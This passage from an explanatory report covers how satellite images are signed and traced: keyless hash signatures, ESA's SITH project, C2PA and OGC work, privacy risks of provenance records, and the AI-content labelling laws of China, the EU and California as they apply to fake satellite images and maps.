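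In the usual form of a keyless signature, a service collects the hashes of many files at the same moment and combines them in pairs until one hash represents the whole batch, as a publisher can do with the tiles of one image. The service then publishes that hash where nobody can change it unnoticed. In a batch of about a million files, each owner needs to keep only 20 hashes to prove that a file was included. A forger would have to find an altered image that leads to the same published hash, which is practically impossible.

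A keyless signature proves that a file existed in a given form at a given time, but the hashes don't identify who submitted it, so that information has to come from the service's login and records. A C2PA signer must protect a key, because a thief who copies it can sign forgeries. With SITH, customers must trust the service to identify its users properly. ESA also plans to rate the trustworthiness of suppliers using background checks and certifications, whereas C2PA's trust lists only specify whose certificates to accept. A rating could help an insurance company buying from an unfamiliar supplier, but small suppliers without certifications might lose customers even though their images are genuine.

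ESA's page lists SITH as an ongoing project, with an update dated 7 March 2025. By then the team had collected requirements, chosen software and drawn the first version of the user interface. There is no public sign that the service was running by December 2026.

### Who signs satellite images

Newspaper readers can rarely, if ever, check a signature on a satellite image, because the large commercial suppliers to the press don't appear to publish images with signatures that readers can verify. Vantor's delivery metadata, described earlier, reaches only its customers. Suppliers may sign files for governments without announcing it. The Spanish government's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2025), praises the EU's Copernicus programme for the standardised, open metadata on its Sentinel images. Such metadata makes later checks easier, but without a signature a forger can change it along with the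 image.

The Open Geospatial Consortium (OGC), which sets technical standards for map and satellite data, wants software from different organisations to be able to trace where data came from. It experimented with digital signatures and certificates of provenance in its Testbed-19 trial, which doesn't oblige any operator to sign. A common format matters because a single picture may pass through a ground station, a supplier, a GIS and a newspaper's picture desk, and if one of them can't read the provenance record, it is lost at that point.

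The Spanish portal also recommends storing records on a blockchain, a shared list that is very hard to alter, and mentions an ESA project, the Trusted Data Framework, that explores this. A blockchain can show that nobody has changed a record since it was stored, but not that the original entry, such as its date, was true. Fact-checkers identified the Ras Laffan fakes without such records, by examining the account and the copied smoke, so the portal goes too far when it argues that real and fake images can't be told apart without this kind of traceability.

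### Unsigned images, false claims and privacy

If readers learn to trust signed pictures, they may start to distrust the rest. The World Privacy Forum warns that missing C2PA records can make a system treat a file as less trustworthy. Most genuine pictures have no signature, including nearly all taken before 2021, and a person filming an air strike on an old phone can't add one. A rule that accepted only signed pictures would have excluded the photograph of the graves in Minab. Software can reduce this risk by reporting "no record" in neutral words, but readers may still distrust the picture.

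If people come to expect a label on every generated picture, unlabelled fakes will look more believable. Forgers who use models without watermarks benefit most from this.

A trusted signer can also lie. In 2014 the Russian defence ministry could have put valid signatures on its MH17 images, which would have proved only that the ministry published those exact files with those dates. C2PA's designers don't claim more than this, since the system doesn't check facts. Signed originals with capture times would still have helped investigators, who could have compared them with other satellites' images, and the ministry couldn't later have disowned them. The problem is greatest when a state owns the satellite, the ground station and the keys, because nobody outside the government is involved in producing or signing the images.

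Privacy matters more for photographs taken on the ground than for satellite images. A record that proves where and when a protester filmed a shooting can also help the police find the protester. C2PA allows people to remove some assertions, such as the location, but not others. In its own study of possible harms, C2PA acknowledges that removed information may sometimes remain accessible and that governments could misuse the system. Using the system is meant to be voluntary, but an app could switch it on for everyone, or a platform could penalise people who refuse. With satellite images, the photographer is a company, but a record naming the customer could reveal which journalist had ordered an image of a military base. A supplier can avoid this by signing the capture data without including the customer's order.

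### Labelling laws

Three sets of rules now require companies to mark generated content. The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026, which gave some companies more time. California had already postponed its AI Transparency Act, which was due to start on 1 January 2026.

| Law | Starts | Later dates |
|---|---|---|
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for the marking duty on generators already on the market before 2 August |
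| California's AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2027 for large online platforms and sites that host models, 1 January 2028 for makers of cameras and recorders |

China's labelling measures require online services to put a visible label on generated content that might mislead the public, and a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the provider and gives the content a reference number. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn viewers that the content is generated. If they find only traces of AI, they must label the content as suspected. People who post generated content must declare it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the service must explain the user's responsibilities and keep a record for at least six months. The rules cover all images, so they apply to generated satellite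 images and pictures of maps. A screenshot of a copy supplied without the visible label would also lack the hidden one.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide generators to mark generated sound, images, video and text so that software can recognise them, as far as this is technically feasible. Organisations that use generators to publish deepfakes must disclose that AI made or altered the content. The Act's definition of a deepfake includes places and events as well as people, so it clearly covers a false satellite image of a real air base. It also covers a false picture of a map if the map passes for a real one. It is less clear whether the definition covers a GIS file with a false border, since the file holds coordinates rather than a picture.

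It isn't always clear how the EU's exceptions apply to satellite images. Providers needn't mark the output of tools that help with standard editing or don't substantially change the input. Sharpening an image might qualify. Using a model to invent the ground beneath a cloud probably wouldn't, and Abady and colleagues would want the result labelled either way. Work that is obviously artistic, satirical or fictional needs only a disclosure that doesn't spoil it. Publishers of AI-written text on matters of public interest needn't disclose it if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Some police uses are also exempt. The duty to disclose deepfakes doesn't apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so someone who posts a fake crater for fun doesn't have to label it. Companies that break Article 50 risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide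 turnover, whichever is higher.

California's law applies to companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users and are open to people in the state. They must put a hidden disclosure in generated images, video and sound that names the company and the model and gives the time of creation. They must also offer users a visible label and provide a free detection tool. The law doesn't cover text, such as a written false emergency alert or news report. It does cover generated satellite images and pictures of maps, but a specialised generator such as GeoSynth is unlikely to have a million users. From January 2027 large platforms will have to show users the provenance data they find and may not knowingly remove it, which could fix one of the weakest points in the provenance chain. The 2028 rules for recording devices were written for phones, cameras and voice recorders, and probably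 don't apply to satellites because they aren't sold in shops.

These laws can't ensure that an image made with an open model on a private computer carries a watermark, because the user can leave out the step that adds it. The EU doesn't exempt open-source generators from Article 50, but it has no practical way to find every modified copy. From January 2027, California prohibits sites that offer models for download from knowingly hosting generators that don't add the hidden disclosure. This may make those generators harder to find, but it won't remove copies that people already have.

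Governments are harder to reach. The EU's Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not require a European army to mark a false satellite image made with such a system. A foreign state has even less reason to comply. The Tehran Times posted the fake Bahrain image far from any European or Californian regulator, and the trace that helped expose it came from the forger's use of Google's software. A state agency that trains its own model, or adapts an open one, leaves no such trace.
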